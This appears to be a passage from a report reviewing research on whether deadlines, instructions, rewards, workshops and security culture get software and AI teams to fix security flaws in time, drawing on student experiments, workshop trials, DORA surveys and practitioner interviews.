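Finding a flaw early doesn't help if nobody repairs it in time. Researchers have studied versions of four ways a company can try to change what its developers do: easing their deadlines, telling them to put security first, rewarding secure code and persuading them that security matters. Most of the controlled experiments used students, and the workshop trials in companies had no comparison group.

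### Deadlines

In *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues gave 54 students at Aalto University in Finland the written requirements for a cash machine and, in a later session, for an online shop. The students had to list mistakes in the requirements, such as a missing rule for credit card withdrawals, and outline tests for the finished system. Most attended both sessions and worked under time pressure in one of them.

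The marking scheme created the pressure. A student under pressure who finished in 45 minutes kept the marks they had earned. Finishing in 5 minutes would have multiplied those marks by 1.8, and taking 85 minutes by 0.2.

Students under pressure found 5.9 mistakes an hour, compared with 4.3 for the others, and their tests earned far more marks per hour. They found slightly fewer mistakes in total (4.3 on average, compared with 4.8), but a difference that small could easily be chance. The quality of the two groups' tests was almost identical, and the students under pressure were not noticeably more frustrated or less motivated.

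The experiment was too small to rule out some harm from time pressure. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on the total number of mistakes found runs from a moderate loss to a small gain. Students who spent longer on the task also tended to find more mistakes. Mäntylä and colleagues think that if pressure reduced the total, it did so only because students stopped sooner. A red team with a fixed launch date can't extend its testing, so even if it finds many flaws per hour, the ones it misses may go into the product.

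The effect of pressure may depend on experience. Students who had reviewed requirements before found more mistakes under pressure (5.0, against 4.5 without it), while students new to the task found fewer (4.0, against 4.9). This pattern could also be due to chance, but psychologists have seen it elsewhere. In one experiment, expert golfers putted more accurately when told to hurry, and novices putted less accurately. Many of the Chinese red teamers in *Organization Matters* were beginners, so pressure may hurt their testing most.

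*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure produced more but did worse work. The pressure usually came from errors in estimating costs, and its effects showed up most often during quality assurance. That would make sense if testing comes near the end of a project and has to absorb earlier delays.

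The two results are compatible. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend only moderate pressure, for limited periods, on well-structured tasks. They cite a study of a software consulting company in which medium pressure gave the highest productivity, but warn that changes in staff or project scope can distort such company data. They also cite a ten-person programming experiment in which pressure led to more errors. Running a known list of attacks on an AI model is a well-structured task, unlike inventing a new attack.

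All of these studies examine how hurry affects people's own work. They don't show how a manager under pressure responds to someone else's bad news. Basten and colleagues' experiments on shortcuts came closer, because the students taking part had to choose between admitting a delay and hiding poor work.

### Asking for security

Developers may leave security out because nobody asked for it. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues examined this possibility in a laboratory study in which 20 students wrote code for storing passwords. The researchers told half the students that the study was about how easy programming tools are to use, and told the other half to store the passwords securely, which means keeping only a scrambled form that a thief can't easily turn back into the password.

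*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who understood the security concepts didn't always write a secure solution. An instruction to consider security can direct developers' attention to it without giving them the skill to implement it. A follow-up by Naiakshina's group found that copying and pasting code had a positive effect on security, while years of experience with the programming language made no significant difference. A company might therefore get more from an instruction if it also supplied secure code to copy.

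Jost, Naiakshina and colleagues asked everyone in their experiment to pay attention to security. They hired developers through the freelance website Upwork and paid each $60 to write part of a small web application, with user accounts and a list of links that users could add to or delete from. One group worked without AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The final sample was 159 people. Two researchers checked each submission by hand for five common weaknesses and gave it a security score from 0 to 5.

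More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, and neither version of Gemini made a significant difference. All the developers were told to care about security, so the experiment can't show how much that request achieved, but it does show that the security of their code can still differ after the same request. The Gemini result is weak evidence about newer tools because the paid version dates from 2024.

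An employer can also make a security measure compulsory. *Light-touch Interventions to Improve Software Development Security* (Weir, Blair and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which Xiao and colleagues interviewed 40 developers about security tools. All 13 whose companies required such tools used them. Only two of the 40 followed a secure development lifecycle, a set of security steps covering a whole project.

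A company can easily check whether a developer has run a tool, but it is harder to tell whether they took the results seriously. For example, if the maker of the invented email assistant required a red-team test before every launch, its product managers could obey the rule and still dispute everything the test found.

### Rewards for better scanner results

Rass and colleagues tested rewards on 84 students in 14 teams at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. During one semester in 2025, each team built a multiplayer Android game with a player app and a server. Eight teams could earn bonus marks for improving their results on three security scanners, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. The other six could earn the same bonus for improving general code quality.

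The bonus was worth up to 20 marks on top of a possible 200, enough to raise a student's final mark by a full grade. Both groups received both kinds of scanner report, and their written instructions differed by one phrase. The researchers didn't tell the students they were part of an experiment.

The researchers measured security by issue density, the number of issues the scanners found divided by the number of lines of code. Suppose a team's first scan finds 40 issues in 8,000 lines, or 5 per 1,000 lines. The next scan finds 30 issues in 10,000 lines, or 3 per 1,000. The ratio of the new density to the old is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, which means that density has fallen by 40%. Each of the last two stages of the project offered up to ten marks:

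bonus = 10 × (1 − ratio)

The team in the example would earn 4 marks. A ratio of 1 or more would earn nothing.

Dividing by lines of code avoids punishing a team for writing a bigger game, but it also lets a team raise its mark by adding clean code instead of fixing issues. Suppose another team starts with the same 40 issues in 8,000 lines, fixes none of them and adds 8,000 lines in which the scanners find nothing. Its ratio is 0.5, so it earns 5 marks, more than the team that ended up with ten fewer issues. This would have been harder to exploit because the students didn't know the exact formula.

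The median density was 0.05 issues per line in the teams rewarded for security and 0.08 in the others. Rass and colleagues compared the groups with a beta regression, a statistical model for proportions, which gave a coefficient of −0.396 (p = 0.0342). This corresponds to a fall of around 30% in the modelled average, from about 9.8 issues per 100 lines to 6.8. If the rewards had no effect and the model's assumptions held, a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time.

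The timing of the difference makes it weaker evidence that the bonus worked. Nobody could earn a bonus in the first of the project's three stages, because the formula needed an earlier scan for comparison. Yet in the model's estimates for server code, the security group was already ahead by about as much at the end of that stage as it was later. The ratio that determined the bonus also didn't differ significantly between the groups. Students knew from the start that a bonus was coming, so they may have written cleaner code from the first week, but the groups may also have differed for reasons unrelated to the reward.

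Several factors other than the reward could explain the gap between the groups. Rass and colleagues assigned whole course sections to each condition, and only one of the four instructors taught in both conditions. The teams rewarded for security were larger, with an average of 6.5 students against 5.3, and wrote more code. After the researchers adjusted for the project stage and for differences between apps and servers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. With only 14 teams, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

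The scanners may have distorted the comparison too. One of them, Detekt, checks the general quality of code written in Kotlin. In a pilot study, it flagged 69 of the 83 issues found in one team's Kotlin code. All 14 apps in the main experiment were in Kotlin, but 11 of the 14 servers were in Java, which may be why the servers looked so much cleaner. If most of the three Kotlin servers belonged to the comparison group, Detekt would also have made the rewards look more effective than they were.

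The average ratio for server code was 4.91 in the security group and 2.73 in the other. By Rass and colleagues' own formula, a ratio above 1 means that issue density has risen, so the higher figure is worse, although they read the result as a sign of greater effort. The difference wasn't significant, and a few teams that began with almost no issues could have produced both averages.

Even a real fall in density might not make a product safer, because the scanners counted trivial and critical issues equally and could find only the kinds of flaw they had patterns for. Nobody tried to break into the finished games. Rass and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a team could plant issues early and remove them later for marks. They saw no obvious sign of such planting in the records of the students' changes.

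An AI company would face a similar problem if it rewarded developers for lowering the success rate of a fixed set of attacks. The developers could train the model to refuse those prompts and leave it vulnerable to slightly different ones. The red team could make this harder by writing new attacks for each assessment and keeping them secret until then.

Grades are also an imperfect substitute for pay. The students had little security training and no customers for their games, while a professional has to weigh a security bonus against salary, promotion and a launch target. Microsoft's decision to tie part of its leaders' pay to security is closer to real conditions, but it had no comparison group. The students also had no control over the scanners, whereas a manager whose bonus depends on having few findings could earn it by narrowing the test.

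### Workshops in three organisations

Charles Weir of Lancaster University and colleagues developed a cheap set of workshops for teams that have no security expert. In the opening session, developers play a game in which they act as product managers, choose security improvements with different costs and learn which attacks get through. They then list who might attack their own product and what those attackers might want. Follow-up meetings over the next few months remind them about security.

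Weir and colleagues first tried this with around 15 developers at a British company of about 50 people that sells planning and accounting software. The workshops and meetings took about 60 hours of the developers' time in total and less than two days of the facilitator's.

Before the workshops, the developers had thought of security mainly as writing each line of code carefully. Afterwards, they added an automatic check for outdated components with known flaws. They also realised that their customers competed with one another and might try to read one another's data, so they began checking who had permission to see what. In a quick poll by a team leader, developers rated the process's effectiveness at a little under 3 out of 5.

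The lead architect said that the new security work had taken up most of the time the company set aside for improving the software's structure, leaving less time to improve its speed and code quality. Measuring only security improvements would leave out this effect on other work.

The researchers had no comparison team because they considered one impractical. Instead, they used the first interviews to work out what the company would have done without the workshops. Its leaders were already interested in security and had planned to study a well-known list of common web flaws, so in their 2018 paper the researchers did not attribute the monthly study sessions that followed to the workshops.

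In *Interventions for Software Security*, Weir, Blair and colleagues (2019) extended the trial to three organisations, each of which received six hours of workshops over three months. In *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues (2019; journal issue 2020) added interviews a year later. The planning-software company is one of the three, so it doesn't count as separate evidence. This time the researchers listed the monthly study sessions among the changes that followed from the workshops, because the company had only talked about them before. Such judgements are hard to avoid without a comparison team.

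The second organisation was a tiny non-profit that gave young people work experience in software. It knew almost nothing about security at the start, but began checking its laptops, protecting its passwords for outside services and listing threats at the start of a project. The third was a team at a long-established multinational. In *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues found no improvement in this team that they could attribute to the workshops, mainly because it was already good at security, though its members said they talked about security more.

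After a year, only the first two organisations agreed to another interview. The non-profit had kept its new habits and taught them to each new group of students, and one student who had shown a talent for spotting threats was about to start a cybersecurity traineeship. The planning-software company still checked its components and replaced flawed ones, but had never cleared the whole list.

The company had dropped its monthly study of common flaws because, the architect explained, "we didn't have the bandwidth on our road map" to deal with the problems people were pointing out. No manager had rejected a particular finding, but the team stopped looking for flaws it had no capacity to fix. This fits Repenning and Sterman's account of teams too busy for prevention. With better training, the team would only have found more flaws it couldn't fix.

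These results are still more encouraging than those for the German dashboard team, which learned about security but didn't change its routines. Weir and colleagues attributed that failure mainly to the workshop's consultant, who pointed out problems but offered few solutions. The teams themselves could also explain the difference, because the non-profit had two adults in charge and could change its habits quickly, unlike the much larger dashboard group.

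The 2020 paper says it proves long-term improvements in code security, but the evidence is thin, consisting of what one architect and one manager said a year later. The paper acknowledges that the trials can't establish how far the teams used the techniques or whether their code became more secure. The architect also said that customers now asked searching questions about security before every purchase, which could have kept the component checks going without any workshop.

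### Putting security to product managers

Developers who want to fix a flaw still need time to do so, and a product manager usually decides how they spend it. Weir, Becker and Blair (2022), in *Incorporating software security*, therefore added a workshop on persuasion and tried the new version with 88 developers in eight organisations. The organisations ranged from a surveying company with 20 staff to a government department with about 6,000.

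The researchers spent an hour or two training one or two people in each organisation, who then led the workshops. After the game, the developers answered the question "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" about their own product. Each developer had three red and three black stickers to vote for the threats they thought most likely and most harmful. In the new workshop, small groups each took one threat and worked out how dealing with it would benefit the organisation.

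Weir and colleagues chose this approach because they had seen product managers struggle to compare a new feature with the risk of something going wrong. Comparing one benefit with another is easier. The developers came up with 50 selling points, only two of which were about avoiding a disaster. The most common was that customers would value a supplier who could advise them on security.

Some of the ideas changed how organisations dealt with clients. A company that built web applications began offering gold, silver and bronze security packages, and chose one for each client by asking ten questions. The team at the government department still thought every improvement was essential, but let its client influence the order in which they were made. A product manager who can't fix everything before launch may find a choice of packages or priorities easier to accept than a demand to fix it all.

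The researchers interviewed some of the developers before the workshops and again about three months later. They used the transcripts to rate how far each group involved product managers in security decisions, from 0 (no mention) to 4 (a standard part of every new project). The rating rose notably in four groups and somewhat in two more.

The scale has a serious weakness, because a team's score could rise without any change in its behaviour. To avoid leading people, the interviewers didn't ask directly about discussions with product managers, and a group that never mentioned them scored 0. A team that already had such discussions might think them too ordinary to mention, but its members would be much more likely to bring them up after a workshop on the subject.

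The ratings also depended on judgement. Two researchers scored the transcripts separately and at first barely agreed (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). After they discussed their differences and rescored everything, agreement on the two activities covered in the paper reached 0.80. They then used the higher of their two ratings for each group, both before and after the workshops.

A further problem with all the trials is that the people who designed the method also evaluated it. Weir invented the security game, led the workshops in the first three organisations and attended those in the other eight. Developers who had spent a day with the researchers may have been reluctant to tell them that it had made no difference. Readers can check some of the judgements against the published detail, and the researchers reported the lukewarm poll and the failure to improve the multinational's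 team, but an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

Weir and colleagues call their result an existence proof, meaning it shows that the workshops can improve discussions with product managers, but not how often they will. They say they have no evidence that the products became more secure. The groups that thought of more selling points tended to improve more, but the researchers acknowledge that the selling points may not have caused the improvement.

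Presenting security as a selling point also works only if clients are willing to pay for it. The developers described some clients who expected security for free and others who wouldn't spend their marketing budget on it. In the invented email case, the safest fix removes the assistant's ability to send messages, which can't be presented as a new feature. A developer could still offer the product manager a choice between launching on time without that function and launching later with it. This is more useful than a warning because the manager can launch the product either way.

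### Security advocates and champions

Many companies leave persuasion to specialists. According to Weir and colleagues, Haney and Lutters surveyed security practitioners and found that their role requires skills in customer service as well as advocacy. On this view, after a tester writes an accurate report, somebody must still find out what worries the product team and help it choose a fix.

Before designing the workshops, Weir and colleagues interviewed 15 security experts, most of them senior, and heard similar advice. One said that telling developers "you must do it this way" would never work, and that developers had to see an advantage in it for themselves. Another, who ran a large education programme, said it "really scares" developers to be shown what the company's own red teams had done.

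Fear may be less useful than that expert believed. The 2018 paper cites a review of 92 studies of programmers' motivation, in which the main motives were solving problems, helping other people and technical challenge, and fear of failure wasn't listed. But nearly all of those studies were about what motivates people to work as programmers. A frightening demonstration could still lead someone to fix a particular flaw, as the working attack on ChatGPT Agent may have done.

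A trainer among the 15 experts said developers were normally willing to do security work, and the difficulty was getting managers to understand that it takes time. If that is typical, many advocates are trying to persuade developers when they need to persuade managers. However, the experts were describing their own successes, and several worked for companies that sell security services.

Security champions are meant to solve part of this problem from inside the team. The same trainer recommended that each team have one person who is more interested in security than the rest, and said, "You need that person in a team, you actually do." This is an experienced trainer's opinion, and the interviews include no comparison of teams with and without a champion.

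Other research gives the idea some indirect support. Weir and colleagues cite a survey of around 50 developers in which the most important reason for adopting a security tool was seeing colleagues use it. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that developers adopted tools mainly because trusted peers recommended them. A champion who uses the tools where colleagues can see could therefore have more influence than a distant security department. But adopting a tool is a much smaller burden for a developer than a late repair is for a product manager, so a champion who is good at encouraging developers to adopt tools may be no help in persuading product managers to accept late repairs.

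The trial in eight organisations gives weak evidence that authority matters more than enthusiasm. Groups gained an average of 3 points on the scale for involving product managers when line managers led the workshops, 2 points when security specialists led them and half a point when developers did. Specialists led only two groups and developers only two, so the skills of a few individuals could explain the whole pattern. Weir and colleagues suggest that managers may be better trained in leading discussions or have more power to introduce new methods.

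Having a security champion can also lead the rest of the team to do less security work. On one team, a single engineer handled nearly all the work of the regular security scans. A company that appoints champions would have to give them time for the role and a way to raise serious findings with someone who can change the launch date.

### Code, practices and talk

The experiments with code came closest to measuring security itself.

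| Study | Comparison | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and colleagues | With and without time pressure | Mistakes found in requirements, and quality of tests |
| Jost and colleagues | No AI, free Gemini and paid Gemini | Five kinds of security weakness, checked by hand |
| Rass and colleagues | Teams with different bonuses | Scanner issues per line of code |
| Weir and colleagues, three organisations | The same teams before and after | Developers' accounts of what they did |
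| Weir and colleagues, eight organisations | The same groups before and after | Developers' accounts of working with product managers |

Jost and colleagues used the most direct measure, because people looked for actual weaknesses in finished code. However, their result concerns experience and AI tools, and a company can't quickly give its developers ten years' experience. Rass and colleagues tested something a company could introduce quickly, but relied on scanners to judge the result. The workshops had the most realistic setting but the weakest measure. Their reports of changed practices, such as the component checks still running a year later, deserve more weight than the ratings of how developers talked about product managers.

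Workshops and rewards could both improve results on these measures without making managers more willing to delay a release. None of the five studies recorded what happened when a serious finding put a launch date at risk.

A company with 20 product teams could test the workshops fairly cheaply. It could randomly choose ten teams to take them now and give them to the other ten six months later. A separate group that did not know which teams had been trained would grade the findings and retest the repairs. Suppose each team received ten serious findings in those six months, giving each half of the company 100. If the trained teams properly repaired 70 of theirs by the deadline and the others 50, luck would be an unlikely explanation for the gap, unless two or three teams accounted for most of it.

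## What surveys show about security culture

Researchers mostly study a company's culture by asking employees to describe it. Companies whose staff describe trust and openness also tend to report more security practices. It is much harder to show that trust led to those practices, or that either makes managers accept a finding that would delay a release.

### Questionnaires about bad news

The sociologist Ron Westrum, who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and healthcare, classifies organisations into three types by how they handle information. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that studies how companies build and run software, describes these types in *Generative organizational culture*.

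| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Power | Rules | Performance |
| People who bring bad news | Punished | Neglected | Trained |
| Responsibility | Shirked | Narrow | Shared |
| Response to failure | Scapegoating | Justice | Inquiry |
| New ideas | Crushed | Treated as a problem | Put into practice |

In the invented email case, a pathological company might take the tester off the project. A bureaucratic company might file the report with a department that has no say over the launch. In a generative company, managers would ask why no one had objected to the design earlier.

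DORA turns the typology into six statements, which employees rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One is "Messengers are not punished when they deliver news of failures or other bad news." Others cover whether people actively seek information and welcome new ideas. The average of the six ratings is the culture score.

An average can hide a low score on the statement about messengers, the one that matters most to a red team. An employee who gives that statement a 2 and the others 6, 5, 6, 5 and 6 has an average of 5, the same as someone who answers 5 throughout. The statements in *Generative organizational culture* mostly refer to "my team", while those in DORA's *Survey Questions* refer to "my organization". A red team could be very open among its own members and still make no progress with the product team, so the "my organization" wording suits security testing better.

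The other common measure is psychological safety. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defines it as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk taking, such as admitting an error or asking for help. Her questionnaire has seven items. The first is "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you," as reproduced in the University of South Carolina's *Team psychological safety assessment*. Agreement indicates low psychological safety, so researchers reverse the score, turning a 2 out of 5 into a 4.

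Psychological safety isn't the same as friendliness. Edmondson points out that members of a close-knit group can be less willing to disagree, which is consistent with the engineers' reports that they found it harder to object when their boss was pleasant.

Edmondson studied 51 teams at one manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and talking about errors, which helped explain their better performance. A team's confidence in its own abilities was not linked to learning behaviour once she accounted for psychological safety. This is some evidence against the idea that only capable teams can risk being open, though confidence is not a direct measure of skill.

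In *A typology of organisational cultures*, Westrum (2004) wrote that proof of culture's effect on safety in medicine was hard to find. He set out to change the fact that its impact remained "a commonsense, rather than a scientific, concept".

### DORA's 2022 survey

The best-known evidence linking culture to software security comes from DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*. More than 1,350 people answered the survey, most of them engineers, operations staff or managers. DORA recruited them through email lists, social media and an online panel, and asked them to pass the survey on.

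DORA found that high-trust, low-blame cultures were 1.6 times as likely as low-trust, high-blame ones to have above-average adoption of certain security practices. If 40% of the low-trust group were above average, 64% of the high-trust group would be. But DORA gives a similar figure for burnout as an odds ratio, and if the 1.6 is also an odds ratio, the high-trust share would be only about 52%.

The security practices came from SLSA, a framework that aims to stop attackers from tampering with software between the writing of the code and its release. DORA asked, for example, whether a central system built every release and whether two trusted people reviewed each change. These protections are useful, but a company could have all of them and still dismiss its red team's findings.

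DORA also asked about practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which are closer to a red team's work, such as running security tests early, reviewing the security of every major feature and dealing with threats effectively. Respondents in generative cultures were no more likely than others to say they followed these practices. DORA reports this in a footnote, but states in its main findings that healthier cultures are more likely to establish both sets of practices.

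DORA suspects that the question format hid a real link. Respondents rated how firmly each SLSA practice was established, but for the NIST practices they agreed or disagreed with statements, and early trials had shown that they tended to agree. This could have hidden a link if so many people agreed that the answers hardly varied. But DORA's culture questions also use an agree–disagree scale, so people who agree with everything should create an apparent link between the two sets of answers, even where none exists.

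### Culture, money and skill

Good security practices might improve people's view of their culture. A team whose central system catches mistakes before release has fewer emergencies and fewer reasons to blame anyone. In the DORA survey, teams with few security practices had 1.4 times the odds of high burnout, and exhausted people probably describe their workplace less favourably. DORA's advice on culture quotes John Shook, who argued that companies should first change what people do rather than how they think. If he is right, security practices may have produced some of the trust.

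Money could produce both a good culture and good security practices, because a rich company can pay for a modern build system and also give its developers enough time to be patient with one another. Security scores were higher in larger organisations, in those that used cloud services and among people who felt that the business invested in their team. DORA thinks most of these factors matter because they go together with either a generative culture or automated building and testing. A survey taken at one moment can't establish whether the culture or the security practices came first.

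Skill is another possible explanation. Competent teams may be better at security and also more pleasant to work in, because less goes wrong. DORA was surprised to find that its SLSA measure seemed to account for much of the benefit of other good engineering practices, and wondered whether the measure was tracking a team's general performance.

Each respondent rated both the culture and the security practices. Someone who likes their employer may give generous answers to both sets of questions, and the answers would then correlate even if culture and practices were unrelated. Asking employees about culture and having outsiders inspect the software would give stronger evidence.

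DORA tests over 100 possible relationships for each report. If none existed, about five would still pass a conventional 5% threshold. DORA acknowledges this danger and tries to repeat its findings every year, but has not always succeeded. Frequently merging small code changes into one main version had been good for software delivery in every survey since 2014, but in 2022 it appeared to be harmful. The 2022 respondents were also much less experienced, with 35% having five years or less in the job, compared with 14% a year earlier.

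DORA's later headline results concern performance rather than security, so they don't confirm the 2022 link between trust and security practices. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) reports that teams with generative cultures had 30% higher organisational performance. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (2025) and concluded that AI tools magnify both the strengths of good organisations and the problems of struggling ones. If that applies to security, a team that already has more findings than it can fix may fall further behind when AI helps it write code faster.

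### When better teams report more errors

In the 1990s Edmondson studied whether better hospital teams made fewer mistakes. Nickisch recounts in *Creating Psychological Safety in the Workplace* that the most effective teams reported more mistakes. Edmondson then wondered whether those teams were simply more willing to talk about them.

Nurses' comments to her support this explanation. One said that because the drugs were so toxic, "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" A hospital that counted only reported errors could have praised the team that was afraid to report them.

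For example, one ward might make 20 drug errors a month and report 18 of them, while another makes 30 and reports 12. The first ward makes a third fewer errors but reports 50% more. If the hospital rewarded low error reports, the first ward would have a reason to stop reporting.

Security records have the same problem. In DORA's separate 2022 research, people who ran tools such as vulnerability scanners during automated builds were nearly twice as likely to report finding a vulnerability in their code or its components. DORA sensibly treats this as a sign that the tools work, not that security has got worse.

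DORA found that people with better-established security practices expected fewer breaches and outages. Those were forecasts, and staff at a company that punishes bad news may also expect few breaches because nobody tells them about near misses. Asking employees how safe they feel is therefore not enough to show how secure a company is.

A company could instead measure what share of the flaws found by an outside red team its own staff had already reported. If the red team finds 40 flaws in each of two products, and the developers had already reported 24 in one and 6 in the other, the shares are 60% and 15%. This measure doesn't penalise a team for speaking up, but it still mixes openness with skill, because developers can't report a flaw they haven't noticed. Interviewers could help to separate the two by asking the second team whether anyone had known about the other 34 flaws.

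### What practitioners think builds a security culture

Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022), in *DASP*, interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists at 25 companies about what leads developers to adopt security practices. Twenty-seven of the 28 talked about whether the organisation promoted or required security, 23 about whether it made security a priority and 20 about cooperation between developers and security staff. Only six raised resistance to change.

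The last figure doesn't show that resistance is rare, because Larios-Vargas and colleagues used the label mainly for reluctance to adopt new ways of working and put complaints about managers who favoured other tasks under a different heading. The figures count how many people raised a subject, not how important they thought it was. Most of the engineers were the researchers' own contacts, so they may not be typical.

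A chief technology officer at a digital publisher thought support from executives was "probably the most important" condition. Developers said they were willing to take on security work if the company gave them time to learn and do it. The planning-software company in Weir and colleagues' trials had interested leaders, but it still dropped its monthly study of flaws for lack of time. Executive support therefore helps little unless executives also change the schedule.

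An engineer at a video game company gave an example of support for security without much effect. He said the company was "pushing for security" and that it announced new rules in a monthly newsletter. But he also said that making the software work mattered more there than making it secure. He could still have answered yes to a survey question about whether his company promoted security.

Zahan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *S3C2 Summit 2023-11*, report similar views from a one-day meeting of 13 practitioners from 11 companies. Participants particularly emphasised "co-creation", in which security staff write the strategy together with the developers who must follow it. They also wanted support from senior leaders and thought security champions were effective. They recommended showing executives the financial risk, since engineers already understood the technical case.

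Some of their companies followed a policy of "guardrails, not gates", which means reducing risk without holding up development. For the email assistant, a guardrail might be a standard component that never passes strangers' text to the part that sends mail. This would prevent the flaw without an argument, but only if the company had built the component before the team began work. When a red team finds a new kind of flaw three weeks before launch, no guardrail for it exists yet, so only a gate can stop the release.

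Other participants did want gates. They discussed the principle "if it isn't safe, it shouldn't build" for automated builds. Another practice required a product manager's approval when developers couldn't immediately fix a flaw in an existing software library. That makes one person clearly responsible for the risk, but that person's targets may depend on the launch.

These are the opinions of people who work on the problem every day, and they agree on many points. Neither the interviews nor the summit compared companies that followed the advice with companies that didn't, so they can't show whether shared rules or executive support lead to more repairs.

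### Managers and developers

Managers and developers can describe the same workplace very differently. *Investigate how developers and managers view security design in software* (Imran, 2023) surveyed seven developers and two managers roughly two months after malware compromised a product they had built. Both managers said that the work environment did not affect security. One thought that developers' skills mattered more, and the other said the team always worked in good spirit.

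Several developers disagreed. One said that the manager had seemed to avoid questions about the product, and that they had lost "a lot of motivation" as a result. Another got slow replies from colleagues and managers, and ended up caring only about finishing the required features. A third never found time to check whether the required features met security guidelines.

All nine respondents thought careless users had contributed to the attack, and one manager called users "click robots". The malware had entered through a client's operating system, so users may well have made mistakes. But people who have just suffered a breach also have a reason to blame someone outside the team. The survey covers only nine people at a company Imran already had a connection with, so it can't show how common such disagreements are.

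Dalela, Giallorenzo and colleagues surveyed 107 people and interviewed 11 for *A Mixed-method Study on Security and Privacy Practices in Danish Companies* (2021), and found a similar mismatch on a larger scale. Among managers and security professionals at large companies, 58% said they relied at least partly on established standards to measure their readiness for attacks, and only 8% used no measure. But 45% of developers at large companies said that security came in after the software was built or not at all, compared with 18% at small and medium-sized companies.

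Both groups may have been telling the truth, because a company can follow a standard and still involve security late. They may also have worked for different companies. The researchers sent the survey to chief executives and asked them to forward it, which probably left out companies whose leaders were not interested in the subject.

The Danish result also complicates DORA's finding that larger organisations have better security scores. Large companies may be more likely to have a central build system but less likely to involve security staff at the design stage. A single "security culture" score would hide that difference and would also depend on how many managers answered. Companies that survey their staff should therefore report managers' and developers' answers separately.

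### Support for testing in principle

Support for safety testing is almost universal when the question doesn't mention trade-offs. *Organization Matters* cites a 2023 survey in which Schuett and colleagues questioned leading experts on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of these experts, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that the laboratories building such systems should assess risks before deployment and use external red teams. The experts gave similar support to tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits and limits on how people may use the models.

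This is strong evidence of agreement about what laboratories ought to do, but it is little help in predicting what they will do in the last three weeks before a launch. OpenAI, for example, used external testers for GPT-4.5, as the experts wanted, but gave METR only a week with the model before release, which left almost no time to act on their findings.

Ordinary software companies show a milder version of the same gap. In DORA's 2022 survey, 66% of respondents agreed that their company built security seamlessly into development, but only 18% agreed strongly. More than half (56%) said their company's security processes slowed development. Some developers said in interviews that new features and fixes consistently took priority over possible security problems.

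A survey of AI company staff would be more informative if it asked about a real decision. It could ask respondents about the last serious finding they knew of, including whether anyone lowered its severity rating and whether the launch date moved. Researchers could ask testers and product managers the same questions and compare their answers. The survey could also show what share of employees have seen managers overrule a finding, which the Axios interviews couldn't.

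Honest answers would be hard to get, given how many AI ethics workers refused to talk to Ali and colleagues. Researchers could collect answers anonymously and avoid asking for technical details, but employees on a small red team might still fear that their managers would recognise the case they described.
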